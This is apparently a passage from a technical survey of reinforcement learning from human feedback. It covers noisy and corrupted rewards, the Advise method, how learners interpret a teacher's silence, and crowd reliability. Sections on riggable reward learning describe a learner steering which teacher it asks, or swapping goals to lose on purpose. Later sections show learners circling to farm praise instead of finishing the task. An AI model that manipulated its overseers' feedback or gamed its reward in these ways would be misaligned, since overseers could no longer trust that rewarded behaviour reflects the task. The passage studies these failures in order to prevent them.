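A third line of research keeps the true reward fixed but allows some of the rewards the learner receives to be false. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, showed that if each reward has the same chance ε of coming from a fixed false source, ordinary Q-learning still converges, but to the optimal values for the mixture of true and false rewards, and these values may favour the wrong action.

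Suppose the right action earns 1 and the wrong one −1, and an attacker replaces 10% of these rewards with −29 and +29 respectively. The mean for the right action becomes 0.9 − 2.9 = −2, and the mean for the wrong action becomes +2. A teacher limited to +1 and −1 can do much less damage. If 10% of the teacher's rewards are mistakes, the means are 0.8 and −0.8, so the right action still has the higher mean. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make mistakes and whether those mistakes are spread evenly.

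Maity and Mitra's robust version of Q-learning stores the rewards for each state and action. It uses half of them to set cut-offs for extreme values, then averages the other half after replacing any reward beyond a cut-off with the cut-off value. Their 2025 paper extends the method to a learner that visits one state at a time. The error falls to a remainder of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of false rewards, and they proved that no method can avoid an error of that order. Reducing the share of false rewards to a quarter of its value therefore only halves the remaining error. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows for false reports of the next state, which a teacher who only rates actions does not give.

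The filter easily catches a reward of −29 among rewards near 1, but when the teacher has only two keys, a mistaken press gives a reward of the same size as a correct one. The 2025 guarantee also requires that each step's reward be false independently of the others, with a probability below one half. But the teacher who overlooks the gap in the wall punishes the robot every time it heads that way. All of the feedback on that move is wrong, so the robot can't learn the shorter route from any average of it, however robust.

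### When the learner can steer the teacher

A learner that trains on a person's feedback while the person is still giving it may influence what it is taught. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, give the example of a child who will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would say banker and the father doctor. If success as a banker gives a reward of 10 and success as a doctor a reward of 1, and the child knows what each parent would say, the child does best by asking the mother. The child then learns nothing from her answer, because choosing whom to ask already determined it.

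Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A learner can still gain by manipulating a process that is not riggable. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable, but the program does better by swapping because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, under which the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot affect.

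A teacher whose ratings depend on the robot's earlier behaviour violates that assumption. A myopic learner will not plan to exploit this, but with a larger discount factor γ, an action that makes the teacher more generous later can have a higher value than one that does the task well.

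## Mistaken and inconsistent feedback

How much harm false rewards do depends on how common they are and where they fall. With a human teacher, both depend on what caused the error. Feedback can mislead the learner in several ways:

- The teacher makes a slip, such as hitting the praise key instead of the blame key.
- The teacher misjudges the action, like the one who overlooks the gap in the wall.
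- The same teacher rates the same action differently on different occasions, a problem that *Pref-GUIDE* reports is common with live numerical ratings.
- Two teachers disagree, because one of them is wrong or because they want different things.
- The teacher gives no rating, which may mean approval, disapproval or inattention.

When a teacher gives a wrong rating by accident, later ratings outweigh it, because such slips are more or less random. Later ratings reinforce a misjudgement, though, because the teacher usually makes it again whenever the learner repeats the action.

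### How often teachers press the wrong key

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, measured error rates in a task with an obvious right answer. Every two seconds, a rat approached from one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and a cartoon dog in the middle was supposed to run towards it. The dog ran towards one of the four sides, and the teacher could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

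Volunteers gave wrong ratings about 8.5% of the time. In a later study on Mechanical Turk, which paid a bonus for successful teaching, 3.4% of the ratings were wrong. Most of these errors were probably slips, since anyone could see where the rat was. One participant "kept getting mixed up at first and hitting the wrong buttons", and another blamed bad timing.

Teachers make far more errors in faster tasks. In the mountain car study by Bignold and colleagues, recommendations were correct almost twice as often as ratings, so the ratings can't have been correct much more than half the time. Late presses probably caused many of those errors, so an error rate depends on the teacher, the task and the interface.

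When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can only measure how often raters agree. If two teachers each label an action right or wrong, and each errs independently with probability $e$, they agree with probability

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Two teachers who each have an error rate of 8.5% would agree on 84% of actions. If they agree on only 75%, each would have an error rate of about 15%. The true error rate may be higher, because teachers who make the same mistake also agree.

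### What a flipped sign costs

Suppose an action deserves +1, but with probability $e$ the learner receives −1 instead. The average rating is then

$$(1-e)\times 1 + e\times(-1) = 1-2e$$

An action that deserves −1 gets an average of $-(1-2e)$. Errors therefore shrink the signal, while the average of $n$ ratings still varies by chance with a standard deviation of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the signal $z$ standard deviations away from zero, the learner needs about

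$$n = \frac{z^2}{(1-2e)^2}$$

ratings. The table shows how many ratings of one action it takes for the majority to be right at least 99% of the time.

| Error rate | Average rating of a right action | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (Mechanical Turk) | 0.93 | 3 |
| 8.5% (volunteers) | 0.83 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 13 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 31 |
| 45% | 0.10 | about 540 |

A patient teacher can make up for mistakes by repeating ratings when the error rate is no higher than about 20%. Near 50%, this would take more repetitions than any teacher has time to give.

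If the error rate is the same everywhere and below one half, the mistakes don't change which action a myopic learner prefers, because they multiply every average rating by the same positive number. The same reasoning applies to a far-sighted learner that gets a rating at every step.

Uneven errors are more dangerous for the far-sighted learner. For example, a hospital robot can reach a ward through a crowded staff corridor or an empty corridor reserved for patients. Both routes take one turn and then four moves, and the teacher wants the robot to use the staff corridor. The teacher should give +1 for the turn into the staff corridor, −1 for the turn into the patients' corridor, and +1 for careful driving on each later move. The staff corridor should therefore earn 5 in total and the patients' corridor 3.

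Now suppose the crowd blocks the teacher's view, so that 40% of the ratings in the staff corridor are wrong and all the others are right. Each of the four moves there earns 0.2 on average, so the staff route earns 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. With γ = 1, the robot learns to use the patients' corridor, which still earns 3. It makes the same mistake at any error rate above 25% in the staff corridor. A myopic robot compares only the two turns and chooses correctly.

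### Advise and the weight of a label

A learner that knows how reliable its teacher is can calculate how much to trust each label. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) bases its method, Advise, on this calculation. It defines consistency, $C$, as the probability that a label of "right" or "wrong" is correct, and assumes that labelling errors are independent of one another.

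Say an action has received $r$ "right" labels and $w$ "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of these labels is proportional to $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^r C^w$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r - w$$

With $C = 0.8$ and three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985. With $C = 0.55$, the same lead gives only 0.166 / (0.166 + 0.091) = 0.646. The less reliable teacher would need a lead of 21 labels to reach 0.985.

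The formula uses only the difference between the counts, so 103 "right" labels and 100 "wrong" ones also give 0.985 at $C = 0.8$. A teacher who is correct 80% of the time would almost never produce such an even split, so the split suggests that the assumed consistency is wrong or that the action is hard to judge. The formula's result doesn't reflect either possibility.

When exactly one action in each state is right, labels on the other actions matter too:

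$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

In the grid, three "right" labels for moving up and none for the other three moves give "up" a probability of 0.955. This is lower than 0.985 because "up" started with a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

Advise works alongside a coded reward. A standard learner estimates from that reward how likely each action is to be the best, and Advise multiplies these estimates by the probabilities it derives from the labels. With two actions, if the standard learner gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the labels give it 0.985, the combined probability is about 0.965. As the standard learner gains experience, its estimates become more certain and can outweigh a few wrong labels.

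### Tests with simulated teachers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a five-by-five version of Pac-Man and a four-by-four version of Frogger, a game about crossing a road. Somebody marked the best action in every state beforehand, and during the experiments a program, not a person, gave feedback based on these marks. The program withheld some of the feedback and made some of it wrong, so the researchers could set its amount and accuracy exactly.

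"Policy Shaping: Integrating Human Feedback with Reinforcement Learning" compares Advise with three methods from Knox and Stone's experiments, with 300 games in each run. The Pac-Man results below show the gain over learning without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward. Negative numbers mean the teacher made learning worse.

| Simulated feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
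|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |

Advise did not always perform best, but it was the only method that gave almost no weight to feedback from an almost useless teacher. The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of $C$ while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback.

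A further test of action biasing partly answers this objection. Counting each label as 1,000 points sped up learning in Pac-Man when 80% of the labels were correct. When only 55% were correct, the same setting made the learner perform far worse than one without a teacher, and the best setting was zero points. A designer who treats feedback as reward therefore also has to know how reliable the teacher is and work out the right number of points for each task. On a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other three methods made almost no difference with their old settings.

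Advise tolerated some wrong estimates of $C$. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the learner behave almost as if it had no teacher, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues recommend overestimating $C$ slightly, but warn that overestimating can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare. At $C = 1$, one mistaken label on an action with no other labels makes the learner certain of a false conclusion about that action.

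These versions of the games were small enough for Advise to count labels separately for each state. In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that learns from noisy labels which actions are best, again in simulation.

### Advise with 26 people

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with real people. The 26 participants watched recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after each action, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The learner then played 1,000 games using these labels and the coded reward. The researchers set $C$ to 0.7 without measuring how accurate the participants were.

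| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. The simulated teacher knew one winning policy and labelled any other action bad, even if it also led to a win, while people accepted several ways of winning. This is good evidence that ordinary people's labels are useful to Advise, but the simulated teacher was a weak baseline because its errors came from applying one rigid standard.

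The pause after each action removed most of the timing problem, and the teachers never had to respond to a changing learner because the games were recordings. Live teaching would probably produce less accurate labels.

### What silence means

The people in this experiment gave no label 30% of the time. Advise and TAMER both ignore silence, so they lose a lot of information from some teachers. For example, if a dog trainer rewards good behaviour with treats and never punishes, withholding a treat also gives the dog information.

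Loftin and colleagues model this with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The probabilities of silence are then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

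With ε = 0.05, three kinds of teacher give three different meanings to silence:

| Teacher | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises but rarely blames | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Blames but rarely praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

If the learner starts with a 50% probability that an action was right, silence lowers that probability to 14% when the teacher rarely blames and raises it to 86% when the teacher rarely praises. Silence from a teacher who praises as readily as they blame leaves it at 50%.

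Loftin and colleagues found all these habits among real teachers. In the volunteers' 227 sessions with the dog, teachers usually responded to right actions but not wrong ones in 55% of sessions, and to both in 41%. They relied mainly on blame in only six sessions. The researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, where teaching by reward alone is common. On Mechanical Turk, teachers responded to both kinds of action in 86% of sessions and relied mainly on praise in 11%. Teachers' habits did not depend significantly on whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot.

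A program can infer during training when a teacher tends to stay silent. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL first uses explicit ratings to work out the right action in some situations. It then checks whether the teacher was silent more often after right or wrong actions there, and uses the result to interpret silence elsewhere. This may change which actions it classes as right, so it repeats both steps until its policy stops changing. An earlier version, SABL, requires the designer to specify the teacher's tendency in advance.

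In a study with volunteers, I-SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions of the rat in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which treated silence as meaningless. The difference was statistically significant, although only 26 of the 43 volunteers finished training at least one learner. Many of them had experience with dogs. I-SABL would have less of an advantage with trainers who usually respond to everything.

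SABL had already beaten two reward-based learners in an earlier study, without getting any information from silence. It learned all the responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that averaged the ratings as rewards and 19% for one that also counted silence as zero. One difference was that SABL used only the last press after each action, while the other two added up all the presses. A teacher who hit the wrong key could therefore correct it immediately when training SABL.

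Misreading a teacher's silence is worse than ignoring it. In a simulated grid with 192 possible policies, Loftin and colleagues tested learners with a program that played the teacher and mostly gave blame. I-SABL identified the right policy after 76 steps and 15 ratings on average, while SABL took 191 steps and 37 ratings when it ignored silence. When SABL assumed that the teacher mostly gave praise, it failed to learn the policy in most runs, because it took silence after a correct action as a sign of error.

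Cederborg and colleagues got better results in Pac-Man when their learner treated silence as approval, even with teachers who had been told that silence meant "bad". But the play in the recorded games was fairly good, and labelling every action in them "good" also worked better than labelling every action "bad", so the result doesn't establish that people usually mean approval when they are silent.

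None of these methods can distinguish a satisfied teacher from an absent one. If a teacher who mostly gives blame leaves the room, I-SABL will treat everything the learner does next as probably right. A designer can avoid this by adding a key that means "I'm watching and have no complaint", but pressing it is extra work for the teacher.

### Several teachers

More teachers can provide more ratings, but they aren't all equally reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* describes crowd-sourced judgements as inevitably unreliable, inconsistent or even adversarial. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore extended Advise to estimate each teacher's consistency separately. Their program estimates which actions are right, checks how often each teacher's labels match those estimates, and uses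 the resulting reliabilities to improve the estimates, repeating the process as labels arrive.

Suppose four teachers have consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The most reliable one labels an action "wrong" and the other three label it "right". A majority vote would accept the action. Under the Advise formula, each "right" label multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$ and each "wrong" label divides them by it:

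$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.29$$

Odds of 0.29 correspond to a probability of 22%, so the learner should probably reject the action. If the learner knows that the worst teacher is wrong 70% of the time, it should treat that teacher's approval as evidence against the action.

Erskine and colleagues first tested the estimates in Pac-Man. A learner that assumed a consistency of 0.8 did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while one that estimated the value did well at every level. When 0.8 was correct, the fixed value worked slightly better, since the learner had nothing to estimate.

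They then combined four simulated teachers with the reliabilities above and let the learner ask about the actions it was least sure of. On a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the learner had to choose insulin doses. These are the shares of time during training that three virtual patients' blood glucose stayed in the healthy range:

| Virtual patient | No teachers | Questions at random | Questions about uncertain actions |
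|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The crowd helped a great deal, even when one of its teachers was usually wrong. Choosing the questions carefully also helped, unlike in SPARQ's cube-picking test. Erskine and colleagues suggest that careful choice matters most when few routes lead to success. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, it made almost no difference on an easy map but raised the learner's total score by 38% on the map with the most unavoidable bottlenecks.

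Estimating reliability assumes that there is one right answer. Suppose three people want a household robot to work quickly and a fourth wants it to work quietly. The program would rate the fourth person as unreliable and discount their labels, although that person has made no mistake. Erskine and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that instead models a range of preferences and the hidden circumstances behind them. A robot with several users may need to learn separate policies, or somebody has to decide whose wishes count.

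### When everyone makes the same mistake

Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer but sometimes communicates it wrongly. This assumption describes slips well but doesn't account for misjudgements. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

If the teacher who overlooks the gap in the wall labels the move towards it "wrong" ten times, Advise at $C = 0.8$ gives the move odds of about one in a million of being right. All ten labels come from the same false belief, so together they contain hardly more information than the first, but the formula treats them as ten independent observations. Adding teachers has the same weakness, because if all four overlook the gap, their agreement raises the program's estimate of how reliable they are.

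Even partly shared errors limit what a crowd can contribute. If the errors of any two teachers have a correlation of ρ, the average of $n$ ratings is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 teachers are worth about ten, and no number of teachers is worth more. At a 30% error rate, the learner needed 31 independent ratings to be 99% sure of one action, so this crowd could never provide enough.

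The successful results for Advise, I-SABL and crowds don't test systematic errors well. Most used simulated teachers whose errors were independent, and the task with the rat was too easy for people to share a false belief about it. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that most methods treat people as noisy but unbiased. They call B-Pref, a set of simulated teachers that includes systematic mistakes, a step forward, but note that it isn't based on human data. They want models of people that vary with the person and the situation and change over time. Such models could help a learner recognise a known bias, but it would still need outside evidence to discover a new one.

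A coded reward can supply that evidence. Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues added spoken feedback to a robot's reward in 2010. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (2019) uses a person's corrections to guide what an actor-critic learner tries. Such a learner has one component that chooses actions and another that estimates their value. The paper reports that the method withstands erroneous corrections. If feedback only guides exploration, the learner can still try the gap, find that it saves six steps, and use it despite the teacher's feedback.

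When the teacher replaces the coded reward, nothing in the learner's data shows that the shorter route is better. With two possible actions, the labels alone don't even show whether most teachers are usually right or usually wrong. Swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout, and replacing every consistency $C$ with $1-C$, gives a second explanation that fits the labels equally well. The crowd version of Advise can use the coded reward to choose between the two explanations. Without a coded reward, the designer has to assume that most teachers are right more often than not, or check some of their answers independently.

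## Why people's praise leads learners into loops

Even if a teacher judges every move correctly, a learner that seeks long-term reward may learn never to finish its task. People praise a move because it was right, because they want to encourage the learner, or because they want to point out what it should do next. The learner counts all of this praise as reward, and it may collect more by repeating a loop of moves than by reaching the goal.

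### Encouragement and directions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated cook, to bake a cake. A teacher could send any reward from −1 to 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. All but one of the teachers succeeded. On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive, so praise was much more common than blame.

Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 teachers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie usually performed worst. Her progress therefore doesn't explain their preference for praise. Knox and Stone also added up the feedback of 46 people who had taught TAMER learners to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Forty-five gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the teachers of the eight Tetris learners that couldn't clear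 10 lines per game gave more praise than blame.

Some of Sophie's teachers said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people treat the learner as a social being that needs encouragement, or that they stop using blame because it seems to have no effect. Sophie was a Q-learning program, and such programs often show no visible reaction to a single reward. But TAMER learners react to blame quickly, and their teachers favoured praise too, so a lack of response can't be the whole explanation.

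Teachers also used praise to give directions. They could click on an object to show that a reward was about it, and the instructions described these rewards as feedback. For eight teachers, fewer than half of these rewards were about the object Sophie had just used. Fifteen of the 18 teachers praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Leaving it there didn't help to bake a cake, so they must have meant "pick this up", but the program counted it as praise for Sophie's last action.

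### Comments and incentives

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of what teachers are doing. On the reinforcement account, a teacher sets up incentives so that a learner who collects as much reward as possible will do the task. On the communication account, a teacher uses praise to tell the learner that an action was right. Both accounts predict the same feedback when the learner makes a single choice, such as whether to press a lever. Their predictions can differ when a task takes several steps and the learner can go back.

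The experiment used a grid of three by three tiles. A virtual dog was supposed to walk from the bottom left corner to the house, up two tiles and right two tiles, while staying off the four garden tiles. Thirty-nine people rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. The scale ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

Suppose a dog walks up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to its starting tile. The teachers' ratings for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 teachers gave ratings that added up to more than zero for at least one loop. The researchers had asked the teachers what a dog would prefer, so they didn't have to assume that a shock and a treat cancel out. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing.

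These teachers' ratings averaged −0.03 over all the moves, which is not significantly different from zero, so they were not especially generous. A bias towards praise makes loops more likely, but a teacher without that bias can create them too. The loop through the garden contains four moves that deserve praise (three along the path and one out of the garden) and only two that deserve blame.

Fifteen teachers praised right moves and blamed wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Neither account predicted this pattern, which creates even simpler loops because the dog can earn praise by pacing up and down the path. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one teacher whose ratings would have suited a dog that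 maximised reward.

People might correct a loop once they see a learner exploit it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 180 people each teach one of six learning programs for ten short "days". Four of the programs maximised reward. The other two treated each rating $f_i$ as evidence about the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher had in mind:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{ratings}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

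Praise for a move raises the probability of the policies that include it, and blame lowers that probability. One of these two programs started with all 2,592 possible policies for the garden equally likely.

People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but taught the whole task only to the two that inferred a policy. The reward maximisers kept collecting praise on the path without entering the house. Their teachers did not respond by praising them less, and gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

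A simulated teacher could teach all six programs, including the reward maximisers, by giving a large reward for entering the house, giving nothing for other correct moves and punishing mistakes. The result therefore depends on how people teach. The same difference appeared when the programs stopped making random moves and when the screen showed a child instead of a dog. However, the teachers had only ten short days and no explanation of how their learner worked, so people with more practice or better instructions might do better.

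People also seem to interpret punishment from other people as communication. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Why circling can be worth more than arriving

In *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a trainer gives a pigeon food for each step towards a button to tell it that it is going the right way. But if the pigeon maximises food, a step away from the button also becomes valuable, because the pigeon can then earn food for the same step again.

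Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call a repeatable loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. In the 30-cell grid, a teacher who gives +1 for each correct move and stays silent when the robot steps back creates one. A robot that steps forward and back earns an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor γ below 1, earning 0.5 per step forever is worth

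$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.5\,\gamma^t = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the teacher also gives 10 extra points when the robot reaches the goal. The correct route of 19 steps is then worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{18}\gamma^t + 10\,\gamma^{18}$$

| Behaviour | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling forever | 1.67 | 50 | no limit |
| Walking to the goal | 3.35 | 25.7 | 29 |

At γ = 0.99, circling is worth almost twice as much as walking to the goal. At γ = 0.7, walking to the goal is worth more, but the 10-point bonus adds almost nothing because it is worth only about 0.016 from the start cell. The robot heads for the goal because the next few correct moves earn 1 each, while circling earns an average of 0.5 per move.

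With γ = 0.99, a robot in the last cell before the goal can get about 50 points by turning back and circling. For a bigger bonus to stop this, the teacher would have to press the praise key about 50 times when the robot arrives. At γ = 1, no finite number of presses is enough.

The teacher can break this loop by giving −1 for each step back, so that the two moves cancel out. But the grid has many other loops, and the blame in each must at least equal the praise. Ho and colleagues point out that the number of punishments needed grows with the task, and that the teacher has to foresee which loops the praise will create. If the teacher misses a punishment, a loop may again give the learner more praise than blame.

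### Cars that never arrive

Knox and Stone tested the effect of the discount factor using feedback from 19 people who had taught the mountain car. They made a fixed reward model from each person's feedback. A learner then practised on each model for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

Over the last 500 attempts, the car got the worst possible score with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The researchers watched the learners for five of the models at γ = 1, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

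These learners did well at the algorithm's objective, collecting more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 with every model. But at γ = 1, the cars performed well at first and then stopped reaching the goal as training went on, a failure that a designer who tracked only the total reward would have seen as an improvement.

The 19 people had taught a myopic learner, though, and might have taught differently if they had seen the car circling. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in the grid, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They used a learner that they named VI-TAMER in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. It combines TAMER's model of the teacher, $\hat{H}$, with value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state:

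$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

VI-TAMER has a model of the grid and updates all 30 cells about 40 times during each step, so its behaviour is close to the best possible for the feedback so far. If the robot doesn't reach the goal, the likely cause is the combination of feedback and discount factor rather than too little planning.

After Knox and Stone removed incomplete and unusable sessions, 42 teachers remained, between 7 and 10 for each discount factor (γ). Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) than at γ = 0. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

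The teachers adapted to their learners. At γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than blame, while at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave more blame. One teacher at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key "worked". In each group, every robot that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any robot that reached it. The ratio that separated failure from success was lower at higher discount factors, so teachers of far-sighted learners had to be harsher to succeed.

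Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit at the end of training. Half of the models from teachers who had given mostly blame also contained one. A teacher whose feedback is negative overall can still leave a loop somewhere in the grid where the rewards outweigh the penalties.

The designer could turn every press into a negative number, so that each extra step lowers the robot's total reward, as it does under the coded reward of −1 per move. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every way of ending the task is a success. If the grid also contained a pit, a robot that received only negative rewards would do best to end the episode as soon as possible, even by falling in.

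### Looking only at the next press

A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a small discount factor. At γ = 0, a loop has no advantage because the learner counts only the immediate reward.

A myopic learner also treats praise much as many teachers intend it. If praise means that a move was right, the learner should repeat the move for that reason, without counting the praise it could earn later. This helps explain why earlier systems that learned from people used unusually low discount factors, although their designers had not described the pattern.

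Myopia doesn't help with every style of teaching. The 16 people who praised any step onto the garden path gave a myopic dog no reason to prefer walking towards the house over walking away from it. Each of them rated isolated moves by different dogs, and they might have noticed the problem if they had instead rated a single dog that kept turning back.

The main drawback of myopic learning is that the teacher has to judge the right move everywhere the learner may need to go. The learner's reward model captures which moves earned praise, but not what they were supposed to lead to. If the teacher has praised a route through a doorway and somebody later closes the door, the learner can't use that model to work out a detour. With a higher discount factor, praise for reaching the goal also raises the value of the cells around it, so a learner with a model of the layout can plan another route to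 the goal.

### Starting again at the goal

To keep that ability, Knox and Stone made the task continuing instead of episodic by connecting the goal to the start cell. In an episodic task, the attempt and all further reward end at the goal, so if a teacher mostly gives praise, reaching the goal is a kind of punishment. In a continuing task, the learner can still earn reward after reaching the goal. A robot that arrived there immediately began another run, and its value estimates included the praise it could earn in that run.

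This removes the effect of a teacher's general generosity. Suppose a teacher adds the same amount $c$ to the reward for every step. In a continuing task with γ below 1, the value of every action rises by

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

so the best action stays the same. In an episodic task, the addition is worth more on a longer route. Over a route of $n$ steps it comes to

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

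In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, circling is still worth 50, but walking to the goal is worth 148 because the robot can repeat the whole route, including the bonus of 10. Circling would be worth more only if it earned more per step than the full route. That could happen if the teacher pressed the praise key many times for each move through one difficult corridor and stayed silent on the way back.

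Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 teachers. Nineteen of the 23 robots trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal five times within 300 steps, as did 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The lower success rate at γ = 1 is unsurprising, because total reward can grow without limit in a task that never ends. Success rates at the four discount factors below 1 did not differ significantly. Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 result as the first known success in training a far-sighted learner from live human reward.

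Since myopic robots had done about as well, the researchers tested what else the successful robots had learned. They first placed each robot, in turn, in ten cells off the best route. Of the 19 successful robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells within 100 steps. Robots trained at lower discount factors did so less often. Some robots may have visited these cells more than others did during training, which weakens the comparison.

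The researchers then put an obstacle two cells below the goal, blocking the best route. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 still reached the goal within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or 0.7. This is good evidence that far-sighted learners can pick up the purpose of a task from a person's feedback.

However, more than half of the robots trained at γ = 0.99 failed this test. A high discount factor lets a learner use information about the goal, but the teacher has to provide that information. A reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere does so. Giving +1 for each move along the chosen route and −1 for any other move conveys only which route to follow, and many participants described teaching in roughly this way.

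### When the learner updates nearby states more often

VI-TAMER could avoid the loops because it recalculated the value of every cell many times per step. This is possible with 30 cells but not in most real tasks. Many common algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update the states that the learner visits or could soon reach.

To test whether the repair would still work under this limitation, Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that plans by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from the robot's current cell, so it updates nearby cells much more often than distant ones. Both versions used γ = 0.99 and treated the task as continuing. The original took a median of 70 steps to reach the goal for the first time, and the new version took 250. The new version was also much less likely to reach the goal ten times before training ended.

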